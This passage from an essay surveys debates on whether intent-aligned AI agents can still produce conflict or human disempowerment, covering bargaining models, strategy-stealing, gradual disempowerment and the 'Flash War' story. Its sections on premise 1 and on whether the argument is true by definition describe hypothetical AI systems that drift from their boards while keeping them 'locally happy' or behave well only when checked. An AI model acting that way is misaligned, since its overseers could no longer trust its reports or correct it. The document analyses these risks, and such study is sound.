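The car game assumes that each agent knows exactly what its principal wants. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) drops that assumption. It calls a conflict *unendorsed* if the principal would not have endorsed it on reflection when deploying the agent. The timing matters because by the time a dispute breaks out, the principal may be angry enough to approve of it. If principals endorsed every conflict their agents got into, the problem would lie entirely in the principals' motives, as the conflict view holds.

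The post uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace a failure back to the combination of causes behind it. Unendorsed conflict between intent-aligned agents requires two conditions. First, the agents must lack some ability they need to cooperate, or have misunderstood what their principals want about cooperation. Second, consulting the principals must fail to prevent the conflict.

A small bargaining problem shows how faithful agents could meet both conditions. Suppose two companies' agents are dividing a gain of 100 from a joint project. Each can commit in advance to accepting no less than 60 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the gain evenly, and a flexible agent that meets a committed one accepts 40. If both commit, there is no deal. An agent that thinks there is a 90 percent chance the other will stay flexible expects 54 from committing and 49 from staying flexible,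 so it commits. If both agents reason this way, both companies get nothing.

Suppose a failed negotiation would also end a long partnership, costing each company 100, and nobody has told the agents. Committing is then worth only 44, and either company would have wanted its agent to stay flexible. Each agent tried to do what its principal wanted but misjudged how bad a breakdown would be, which satisfies the first condition. An agent can also misjudge its principal's views on bargaining itself, such as which commitments are acceptable. Clifton adds that an agent that learns from human behaviour may copy biases that make people more quarrelsome than they would want to be.

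A faithful agent should arguably check with its principal before doing anything irreversible, but checking won't always prevent these failures. In this example, one question about the partnership would have been enough. In other cases, the agent may be conducting thousands of negotiations at once, or the offer may lapse within seconds. The manager it asks may be just as wrong about what the other side will do. Asking also doesn't help once an agent has made a binding commitment.

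Better technology for making commitments would not necessarily help. Clifton thinks advanced AI systems may be much better than people at making credible promises and proving what they know, though early ones may not be. Such skills could remove many of the usual causes of war, but agents would still sometimes have to commit without knowing what others had committed to. Making commitments more credible could also encourage more threats.

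### Choosing an agent is also a game

Principals may make matters worse before their agents meet. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz study how people choose which agents to deploy. This choice is a game, because how well an agent does often depends on which agents the others have chosen.

In their example, two parties are about to have their agents negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one. Better models increase the total gain from the contract, but whoever uses one bears its cost. The second party can also buy a tool that looks up market prices, which improves the deal a little and gives that party more bargaining power. The payoffs to the first and second party are:

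| | First party: expensive model | First party: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Second party: expensive model, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Second party: cheap model, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Second party: expensive model and tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second party: cheap model and tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first party always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool, so each gets 3.90. If both had paid for expensive models and done without the tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. The loss occurs when the principals choose their agents, even if those agents negotiate faithfully in every cell of this table.

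Madmon and Tennenholtz want a *mediator*, such as the platform that hosts the agents, to change this earlier game. If the platform bans the tool, both parties choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. But the second party gets slightly less than the 3.90 it had before, so it would vote against the ban unless the first party compensated it.

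Sometimes a mediator only has to pick an option and announce it. In another of their examples, one party prefers its agents to negotiate in ordinary language and the other prefers a structured format. If both use the same format, the party that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they use different formats, both lose 2. When each party chooses at random in the proportions that game theory predicts, the formats fail to match about half the time. The mediator can instead toss a coin and announce the format, which gives both parties 4 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the announcement, so nobody has to enforce it. In this respect, the format game is easier to fix than the car game, where the car sent to the beachfront always has an incentive to switch.

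Madmon and Tennenholtz also built an example from records of 13 language models bargaining with each other. Without mediation, the only equilibrium gave the two parties a combined payoff of about 0.073. Restricting both parties to Google's Gemini models raised this by about 11 percent, but only after Madmon and Tennenholtz removed one outdated model from the list. With that model available, the restriction also allowed an equilibrium worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and giving the parties vouchers when both followed the recommendation, raised the combined payoff by about 30 percent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original payoff.

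These gains cover only the effects on the two parties. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can hurt outsiders, such as the makers of tools it discourages, and that intervention sometimes does more harm than leaving a market to correct itself.

### What the mathematics gives each view

Nothing in these models has a collective goal. The theorem uses only the individual players' preferences, abilities and choices, and how well they cooperate, yet these are enough to produce almost any degree of disaster. A defender of the autonomy view therefore can't infer that a process has a direction of its own just because it produced a terrible result that nobody wanted.

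The principals' wants still matter. If the beachfront were worth 4 instead of 2, a car would rather go there than join the other on the Autobahn, and the cars would use different roads. If it were worth less than 3, both cars would still take the Autobahn. A large enough change in what the passengers want can therefore remove the congestion, which counts in favour of the conflict view by the test of explanation.

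But nobody wanted to lose the third point in the car game, and neither passenger gains from its loss. Making the cars more faithful or competent would not bring it back, since they are already perfect in both respects. How much of the point the passengers recover depends on whether they have a timetable and a way to enforce it. The strong conflict view, which traces results to the principals' wants, beliefs and bargaining power, would also have to include their means of reaching and keeping agreements.

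The models also keep the players and their preferences fixed. The autonomy view is mainly about cases where they change because some agents and firms spread at the expense of others, and the theorem does not cover those cases.

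## The argument that aligned agents leave only human conflict

The players in a prisoner's dilemma can only make their choices and collect their payoffs. Capable AI agents could also warn people that the game is going badly, propose a treaty or ask a government to change the rules. The best argument for the conflict view is that faithful agents would do these things.

Much of this case comes from a 2021 debate in the comments on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the systems in the Production Web had failed to serve their own users and owners, which is ordinary misalignment. Christiano agreed. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run consequences of AI, added an argument about governments. Their reasoning and some of Christiano's earlier work together form an argument with four premises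 and a conclusion. "Ruin" here means human extinction, or a permanent loss of control by everyone.

1. A faithful agent warns its principal of a bad collective result.
2. Principals do not want ruin, so they will look for a way out.
3. The actors who could decide the matter are few enough to strike a bargain.
4. Even without a bargain, people with faithful agents can copy any winning strategy and so keep their share of influence.

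Ruin therefore requires either unfaithful agents or people who knowingly take the risk.

If this is right, even the worst outcome happens because an AI agent disobeyed the person it served or because someone knowingly took a risk, and selection, scale and speed add little to the explanation.

### Premise 1: faithful agents give warning

Christiano asked Critch to describe the decisions of one faithful automated chief executive as the web's companies stop benefiting people. A company that served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with the rest of the web and produce as efficiently as it could. It would differ only in what it did with the proceeds. Its chief executive would presumably tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, the chief executive would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to power their factories. Christiano couldn't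 see at what step such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests.

Critch answered that by then the board would have told the chief executive to stop consulting it. At first the two hold regular "alignment check-ins", but these make the company sluggish, so the board asks for fewer. The chief executive may warn that it will then serve the board less well, and the board replies, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. One reason Critch mentions is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

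Critch's answer depends on treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and he thinks it is unsafe to round a number very close to 1 up to 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives a number with more than forty zeros after the decimal point. By this arithmetic, a chief executive that preserved 99.99 percent of what its board cared about in each decision could preserve almost nothing after a million decisions.

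That follows only if the losses compound. If the chief executive notices and corrects its errors, or if the errors offset one another, a million decisions may leave the company about as close to the board's wishes as one decision did. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought Critch's example was far from borderline. He wrote that a system that keeps its principal "locally happy" while drifting away from what the principal really wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He compared it to someone who takes your things and won't give them back when you ask. You could have prevented this by checking every day, but that doesn't excuse them.

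Another commenter suspected that Christiano and Critch were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a small team could correct the AI chief executive in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with. But if correcting it took a large fraction of the effort spent training it, then Christiano's description seems fair. Perhaps Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as systems became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay easy but become too slow for a company under pressure.

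Christiano's reply works against an AI chief executive that drifts without telling the board. It works less well against one that warns the board, "If I stop consulting you, I will get some of this wrong," and then does its best. That system is faithful by Christiano's own definition, because it is trying to do what the board wants, and the board still wants speed after hearing the warning. The first premise is true in this case, but the outcome is the same as it would have been without the warning.

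### Premise 2: principals do not want ruin

Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but the argument holds only if people also act on the warnings they get.

This part of the debate resumed in early 2025, after Jan Kulveit, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and others published *Gradual Disempowerment*. In Duvenaud's summary, the paper argues that a long period of technological unemployment, without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, would make civilisation serve people's interests less and less well, and that this would be hard to resist. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, said he was torn. He found the argument plausible, but he also believed in something like a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that if people lack wisdom, an AI whose job is to satisfy their preferences won't create any.

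Someone may prefer not to upset the status quo, question a cherished belief, or think too hard about a certain subject. An agent that respects these preferences leaves its principal as unprepared as before. A person's preferences also contradict one another, especially when they have to weigh the present against the future. An agent can't satisfy all of them, and which ones it follows may depend on whether it draws attention to the benefits of a decision or to its drawbacks. A person could therefore end up miserable or dead even though the agent had followed their preferences as well as possible.

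Developers might respond by building agents that give more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes considers this a good idea, but points out that the wisdom would then come from the developers. Such an agent would deliberately change its principal's mind, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping people in control. People who are not yet wise would also have to decide to build and use it.

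One reply in the same discussion was that if only 1 percent of people took good advice, humanity's influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold without disappearing, and those people could then help the others to listen. Byrnes answered that some problems can't be solved unless almost everyone listens. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to keep oversight strong, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race to weaken oversight continues. Similarly, he said, if half of American government officials early in the COVID pandemic had asked their AIs how to avoid outlawing tests for the virus, and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, testing might have remained illegal.

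Habits could change, though. Shulman has imagined how the pandemic might have gone if everyone had agreed that AI advisers were exceptionally insightful and reliable. Once experience had shown that following such advice was wise, an official's decision to ignore it might look less like an understandable mistake and more like falsifying the accounts. This seems a reasonable hope where advice has a track record. But nobody will have a track record on the risk of extinction, so officials would have to trust the advisers' advice about it because of their success with other things.

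### Premise 3: the decisive actors are few

Shulman's argument depends less on the general wisdom of the public, because it requires only a handful of governments to act. In 2021 he put the output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies, and sometimes invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

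If each of these governments had an AI adviser that wouldn't lie to it about an approaching catastrophe, the advisers would explain that unregulated havens for AI companies will end in everyone's death, including the top leadership's. Within a country, they would help to identify and suppress any company or product that threatened to overthrow the government. Internationally, a few powers could force a slowdown. They are few enough to negotiate, and rich enough to spend heavily on safety and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Shulman thought their motives would be more like those that have prevented nuclear war than the mostly altruistic motives for cutting emissions.

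Critch wasn't persuaded. He gave a 10 percent or higher chance to a race to the bottom between two or more cultures that ends in involuntary human extinction this century, and at most about 3 percent to a single power taking over the world. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might "wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found a Production Web, with its competing corporate boards, hard to believe in a world where companies and governments both had faithful AI.

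The premise also depends on there being few powerful actors, and Shulman himself noted that AI might allow tiny firms and countries to match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the leading powers could stop them. Seth Herd considers this likely in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects that whoever first controls a faithful AI capable of improving itself may lack the nerve to prevent others from building one. A government would be more likely than a company to try, but it would also risk nuclear war. Such systems might then spread until one of their owners caused a disaster. After discussing the post with readers, Herd concluded that people might survive for a time, though not indefinitely, with a handful of these systems under a few governments, and that the danger might be obvious enough for governments to prevent a wider spread.

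Two governments that want the same deal still have to believe each other. Guest (2026) considers how the United States might reassure rivals who fear that powerful AI will let it dominate them. Their belief that AI could do this matters more than whether it could, because a frightened adversary may take extreme preventive action. Guest recommends a policy of restraint, in which the United States demonstrates that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival, and draws on research about credible commitments between states to suggest how. A faithful adviser could tell each government that restraint was in its interest, but would have a much harder time proving to the other government that the restraint was real.

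Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and AI systems, and argues that miscalculation is especially likely because it is hard to measure what AI can do. Two states whose military strength depended on AI would presumably find it just as hard to measure each other's strength, so they could miscalculate too.

### Cheaper bargaining

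Kosoy thought faithful agents could solve this kind of problem themselves, because their principals can ask them to invent better ways to cooperate. She added that even an uncooperative agent has a reason to make itself cooperative if it sees some chance that its counterparts will do the same. Another commenter asked why Critch's automated chief executives wouldn't each take a coordination plan to their boards and then start talking to the other companies.

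A general reason to take this argument seriously comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining took no time, effort or money and everyone's legal rights were clear, the people affected by a harm could negotiate an efficient arrangement among themselves. In practice, negotiating takes time, so the neighbours of a busy road don't make a deal with every driver who uses it. A thousand parties form 499,500 pairs. If each pair needed an hour's conversation, the talks would take one person more than two centuries of full-time work, but AI agents could hold them all in an afternoon.

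Agents already negotiate small deals, as in Anthropic's market and in companies' negotiations with suppliers. But in these trades both parties gain and nobody else has to agree. Many companies would have to sign a pact to slow down automation, and any company that stayed out could profit from the others' restraint. Making negotiation easier would not remove that temptation. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's contract example, both sides had agents ready to negotiate, and both still did worse than they could have because of the agents they had chosen.

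Duvenaud accepted that agents aligned with their designers' intentions might be enough to avoid such traps. He thought people may be fine if coordinating is easy but might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open" if it is hard, and he expected it to stay hard because competition goes on at so many levels at once. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, imagines one way to make enforcement easier. The leading American and Chinese systems jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between them. No one has built such a system, and both governments would have to be able to check that it really had that purpose.

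Jesse Clifton agrees that people can leave much of the thinking about cooperation to capable AI assistants, but he doesn't expect the first such assistants, or the people overseeing them, to reason clearly about commitments by default. Similar agents might cooperate more easily, since they could better verify things about each other and would tend to share ideas about what is fair. But the people they serve could undo some of this by separately tuning their own agents to bargain for them.

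Easier bargaining may also help the wrong deals first. In the Production Web, faster and more creative negotiation with each other helps automated companies do without everyone else. Critch described the trouble as successful bargaining over simple objectives, such as maximising production, combined with failed bargaining over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. A contract that preserves whatever people value about work is much harder to write than a contract for steel, and if agents make both a thousand times easier, companies may still sign far more of the simple kind.

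### A war that neither side wanted

Critch's post also contains a short story called "Flash War", in which two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons. Each sets its system to respond to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In a second version, people do the monitoring, with orders to retaliate, and a false alarm has the same result. Critch doesn't deny that this is an accident, but he says the practice of deterring threats with threats was also an essential cause, and would have been present whether AI or people controlled the response.

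The original story is a weak objection to the argument, since the leaders knowingly built a machine that could kill everyone by mistake. Clifton rewrote it to remove that feature. In his version, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The mostly faithful systems commit to retaliating at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that the strategy is the best available and won't lead to catastrophe. Then something triggers the commitments, and events move too quickly for anybody to step in. At every step, everyone has done what seemed best for their own side.

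Shulman found it implausible that governments would hand over control so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough for leaders to let it launch nuclear weapons without their approval should not be awful at forecasting nuclear war. Bargaining could still break down and destroy both sides, but on average this shouldn't come as a surprise, because the AI should have estimated its probability accurately.

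Clifton was less sure that leaders would notice the incompetence. A system that outperforms them in many other fields may look trustworthy in this one, and competition may discourage them from testing it for longer. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Leaders might judge the systems correctly only because someone had already built realistic crisis simulations and tools for inspecting how the systems reason about each other, which is the research on AI cooperation that Shulman considered unnecessary. Once a war had begun, a leader who could take back control might still decline, for fear of losing while deliberating.

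Shulman's reply is a good one if agents are about equally skilled at everything. But today's models can do brilliantly at one task and badly at another that looks similar, and crises between nuclear powers are too rare for anyone to test a system on many real ones. Clifton's story therefore seems possible, at least while agents are impressive enough to be trusted but not yet good at handling such crises. It is a problem for the argument because it ends in ruin without any agent being unfaithful or anyone knowing the size of the risk.

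Accurate forecasts would also offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose every adviser correctly puts the chance of a ruinous war at 1 percent a year, and every government accepts that risk. Over 69 years, the chance of avoiding such a war is about 50 percent. If one did happen, nobody would have misjudged the odds, and the war would fit the second half of the conclusion, as the result of a risk that people knowingly took.

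### Premise 4: people can copy any winning strategy

The last premise, *strategy-stealing*, applies if no bargain succeeds. The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. The proof shows that the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied the idea to influence over the long-run future. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. People with equally capable and faithful AI could use their own share to copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence, such as investing in factories or research. They needn't adopt its aims, because money and factories are useful for almost any purpose. If the copying works, people will still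 have about 99 percent of the influence later and can decide what to use it for then.

The same reasoning applies if the competitor is a faithful agent whose principal cares only about growth. Someone who wants a good life for their children can let their agent invest just as aggressively and spend the returns on the children later. Competition then would not favour the first principal's aims, and the future would continue to reflect what people want, roughly in proportion to what they own.

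Christiano discusses several exceptions. Making an AI safe may make it slower or weaker, particularly if people have to approve what it does. A single AI can follow one plan, while people quarrel, obey laws and customs, and disagree about their goals. People are also physically fragile, so a weapon such as an engineered disease could threaten them without threatening a machine. Finally, people care about many things besides influence. If the AI in the example spends everything on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI's 1 unit competes against their 9.9, and it may end up with around 10 percent of the total instead of 1. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss rather than a continuing decline toward zero, and a majority could take some of it back by taxing savers.

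The discussion of the post raised another exception, which is that some people may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This is worse than dropping out of the competition. One critic thought the exceptions made the assumption almost entirely false, but Christiano's conclusion was more hopeful.

Critch argued in 2021 that copying a strategy raises a different difficulty, because it can change the person who copies it. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture devoted to efficiency develops within A, too gradually for the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. It makes A more productive, and B has to respond. Often B can most easily keep its influence by investing in the subculture's companies or imitating them, but this spreads the subculture, which threatens both A and B.

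Christiano asked why the subculture should do better than people who care about human flourishing but invest just as much, and how its members would cooperate across borders. American widget makers who gave their methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose out to those who charged for them, and charging would also benefit the United States. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but ordinary profit-seeking firms would do that anyway. Critch never gave the concrete example of special cooperation that Christiano had asked for. Christiano also calculated, from differences in savings rates, that people who did nothing but accumulate would gain ground only very slowly. The copying argument holds up fairly well in this exchange, provided that faithful agents cost little more than unfaithful ones and that people can still decide what to do with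 the wealth their agents gather.

### Whether self-interest keeps people in charge

Krueger doubts that people will keep that ability. He argues that once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let people reach an informed decision will not survive. He also argues that leaders who worry about losing control will be replaced by those who don't.

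Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took the other side in the 2025 discussion, answered that he had never expected people to make all the decisions. He thought they could let AI run everything, preferably AI that was faithful to them. "Handing off decision making to AIs is fine", he wrote, and what matters is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits". He argued that even people without their own AI representative could ask an AI whether a proposed way of running things would leave them powerless, and vote against it if so. Shareholders and board members wouldn't need to coordinate or be public-spirited to do this, only to want to keep their own power. Kulveit doubted even that, because he thinks leaders largely serve the institutions they appear to direct.

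Krueger then proposed a simple model in which two teams of people and AIs compete, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, but with a guarantee that they will stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A survives but its people are no longer in power.

Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and why the condition would put team B at much of a disadvantage. B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and let people decide later how to use the resources. It also has to keep people alive, but feeding everyone takes only about 1 percent of world output today, and that share would fall as the economy grew. Another participant objected that people want to live as comfortably as they do now, which takes nearly all of today's output.

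To estimate the disadvantage of making AI faithful, Greenblatt imagined two AI companies, A and B, in a winner-takes-all race, with B starting anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If making its AI faithful takes no extra effort, B wins about half the time. If it is difficult, B might delay for a month to work on it and have a 50 percent chance of succeeding. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a one in three chance, so it wins with a faithful AI one time in six, a third as often as in the first case. Greenblatt saw this as a one-time disadvantage caused by the difficulty of making AI faithful, not by a separate process that gradually takes power away from people.

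Krueger pointed out that a faithful AI might offer to build a successor that would make its principals win but had only a 90 percent chance of being faithful, and that they might accept. The principals may face this choice repeatedly. After seven such upgrades at the same odds, the chance that the latest system was still faithful would be below one half, even though the principals knew the risk each time. Greenblatt replied that an AI that wants its principals to stay in power could also help to improve its successors, so that the risk falls over time. Neither had evidence about which is more likely.

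Greenblatt argues only that some people would keep control. He also worries about people using AI to seize power from everybody else, and doesn't think the typical person should find his argument reassuring. He allows that people seeking power separately could in principle damage one another so much that everyone ends up with almost none, but he has seen no plausible story in which this happens. If he is right, what a few people wanted might explain the future, while most people's faithful agents fail to protect them. The conflict view would then be true, because somebody wanted that outcome.

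### Whether the argument is true by definition

When Kosoy said that the systems in the Production Web were misaligned, Critch asked whether she was inferring this from the bad ending or from particular decisions that each system had made. Byrnes similarly complained that Christiano sometimes treats the fact that a person "winds up unhappy or dead" as proof that their agent was misaligned. Some commenters accepted that inference. One wrote that if the outcome is catastrophic, at least some of the agents must have been misaligned in some sense.

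That inference judges faithfulness by results, which is the mistake Großmann warned against. It would make the conclusion true by definition and useless to an engineer, who would have to see whether everyone survived before knowing whether an agent was faithful.

Christiano's best examples don't have this fault. He describes a system that behaves well only when people can check, while understanding that its actions will lead to their deaths. That system is unfaithful at the moment it acts, even if somebody happens to stop it in time. A fair test would therefore look at each decision and ask whether the agent, given what it knew, expected its principal to object if properly informed. The cases from the debate come out differently under this test:

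| Case | What the agent did | Was it faithful? | Did people knowingly take the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive drifts from the board's wishes | Expected the board to object, and kept quiet | No | No |
| The board drops its check-ins to keep pace | Warned the board, then obeyed | Yes | Yes |
| Military systems commit to retaliation | Explained the plan and wrongly called it safe | Yes | No |
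| A principal refuses to think about a danger | Respected the refusal | Arguably | Only in part |

The first two cases fit the conclusion. The board in the second is among the people who knowingly take the risk, but a board can do that in two very different situations. A reckless board would continue even if it could get every competitor to stop. A trapped board would readily sign an agreement to stop, and continues only because stopping alone would ruin the company without saving anyone. Persuasion might help with the reckless board, but the trapped board is already persuaded and needs a way to bind its competitors.

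The war between mistaken systems fits neither of the conclusion's two possibilities. Shulman could rightly call the systems incompetent, but under Christiano's definition an incompetent system can still be faithful. The conclusion needs a third possibility, a mistake that neither the agents nor their principals catch in time. With that added, the argument is no longer true by definition, and its strength depends on how well agents can predict the results of their interactions. Christiano and Shulman expect this skill to come with general capability, while Clifton thinks it may come only after leaders have begun to rely on it.

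## Whether the principals are people or institutions

The conflict view traces what faithful agents do together back to the wants of the people they serve. This is easy to picture for Celine and her folding bike. But the automated chief executives in the Production Web act for companies, and the advisers Shulman imagines would act for governments. A company can go on pursuing growth after its founders have died, and a ministry can enforce a rule that every official in it privately thinks is silly. An agent faithful to such an institution may not be carrying out any person's will.

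### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start by observing that economies and states broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't work without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

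By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and about 60 percent of output has gone to paying for labour for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work.

States need people in several ways. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Governments also need officials to apply the law, and those officials use their own judgement.

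Suppose AI agents take over all this work, and each is faithful to the institution it serves. The tax agents collect revenue from automated companies, and the security agents follow lawful orders. No agent does anything wrong by its institution's standards, but the government no longer loses much by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could gradually stop serving people's interests in this way, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

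Their closest real example is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Its citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and its rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, makes the same comparison and concludes that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to. It also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia. Many oil states treat their citizens generously while giving them little say. That is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, than to *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

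The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's earlier institutions matter as well as its income. But every oil state still needs people for many things, and a fully automated state might not need them at all.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the automated companies to pay everyone an income would shift the burden onto the state. People would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer depended on them. A co-author gave the example that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax.

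### The King's customs

Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI risk, accepts that this could happen to ordinary citizens, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he finds it much harder to see how the people at the top would lose power too. Like Shulman, he expects the people who matter most to be few, perhaps dozens, and to get truthful warnings from faithful AI. He also expects them to own a great deal of capital, which their agents can invest as skilfully as anyone else's. He therefore thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in fewer human hands. He guesses that all people losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

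Kulveit answered that large institutions don't really have dozens of people controlling them, and that the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution. His example was the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs around the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds. Today the office collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or what happens to the money.

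Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would be faithful to. If they served the American state in general, the people in office might just rubber-stamp the systems' decisions. If they served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. A middle option is for agents to work as civil servants do today, taking orders from ministers within laws that a legislature can change and courts can interpret. Kulveit might fairly say that this serves the state more than it serves any particular person.

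Davidson asked why the government's agents would come to serve the state rather than its leaders: "Why don't those humans see it coming and adjust the AI's goals?" He also asked why agents faithful to the state wouldn't pursue its official aims, such as protecting its people.

His second question is hard for Kulveit, because an agent faithful to a constitution has to care about citizens if the constitution requires it. Kulveit's case is stronger if the agents learn the institution's goals from what it rewards in practice, such as revenue collected or unrest prevented. A partial answer to the first question is that people can see a problem without being able to fix it. In his exchange with Greenblatt, Kulveit imagined a citizen whose AI adviser confirms that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would help. The adviser then politely declines to assist, because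 destabilising the government is illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching. A president would have more options than this citizen, but might still need the consent of legislators, judges and officials to change the goals of the state's agents.

Leaders might also see the loss coming and accept it. Another participant imagined a leader choosing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting an AI take over. The more leaders chose this, the harder it would be for the others to stay in power without doing the same. A defender of the conflict view can count this as people knowingly taking a risk.

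Davidson tried to make the strongest case for disempowerment even with alignment solved. In his scenario, AI companies know how to make truthful systems but stop offering them, because such systems criticise the companies and the companies' customers prefer flattery. The companies soon deny that anything has changed, and even their own staff lack an honest adviser. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects, and employees would have good reasons to want truthful models for themselves.

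If he is right and power simply ends up with fewer people, the conflict view survives, much as it did in Greenblatt's argument from self-interest. But Davidson notes that this differs from an ordinary seizure of power because nobody has to plot it. The owners of capital can let markets and politics take their course while everyone else loses influence. What they want would explain why nobody stopped the process, even if they did not want its result.

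### Whether people would let it happen

The history of the British Crown may be a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed. One commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne with more restrictions, and James II was overthrown after he defied Parliament again. The American colonies then broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Parliament could get kings to give up their remaining powers by asking only after all this had happened. By this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is close to the traditional picture of an AI takeover.

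This is a strong objection to the example. People fought over the Crown's powers, and the side that won kept them, as the conflict view would lead us to expect. The discussion also raised less violent reasons for the Crown's decline. Medieval kings depended on wealthy lords, who put up with them partly because a royal court could settle the lords' disputes. Courtiers of Louis XVI read Voltaire, and some aristocrats came to believe sincerely that they should give up privileges. All of these probably contributed to the outcome, so it doesn't show that institutions can get rid of their masters without a struggle.

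Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this complaint. He says that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Countries will also differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it absorb the shock. His term *social singularity* refers to a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by people's expectation of very powerful AI. Such a break could redirect the technology or stop it before that AI arrives.

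Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička thinks they give revolt too little attention. His own examples are not very reassuring, though. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about what gives people leverage, resistance would have to come while institutions still needed human labour. Jedlička allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. He expects such a conflict to set people who depend on the AI industry against people it has pushed aside. In that case, a struggle between groups of people would settle the outcome after all.

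### Decisions that most members reject

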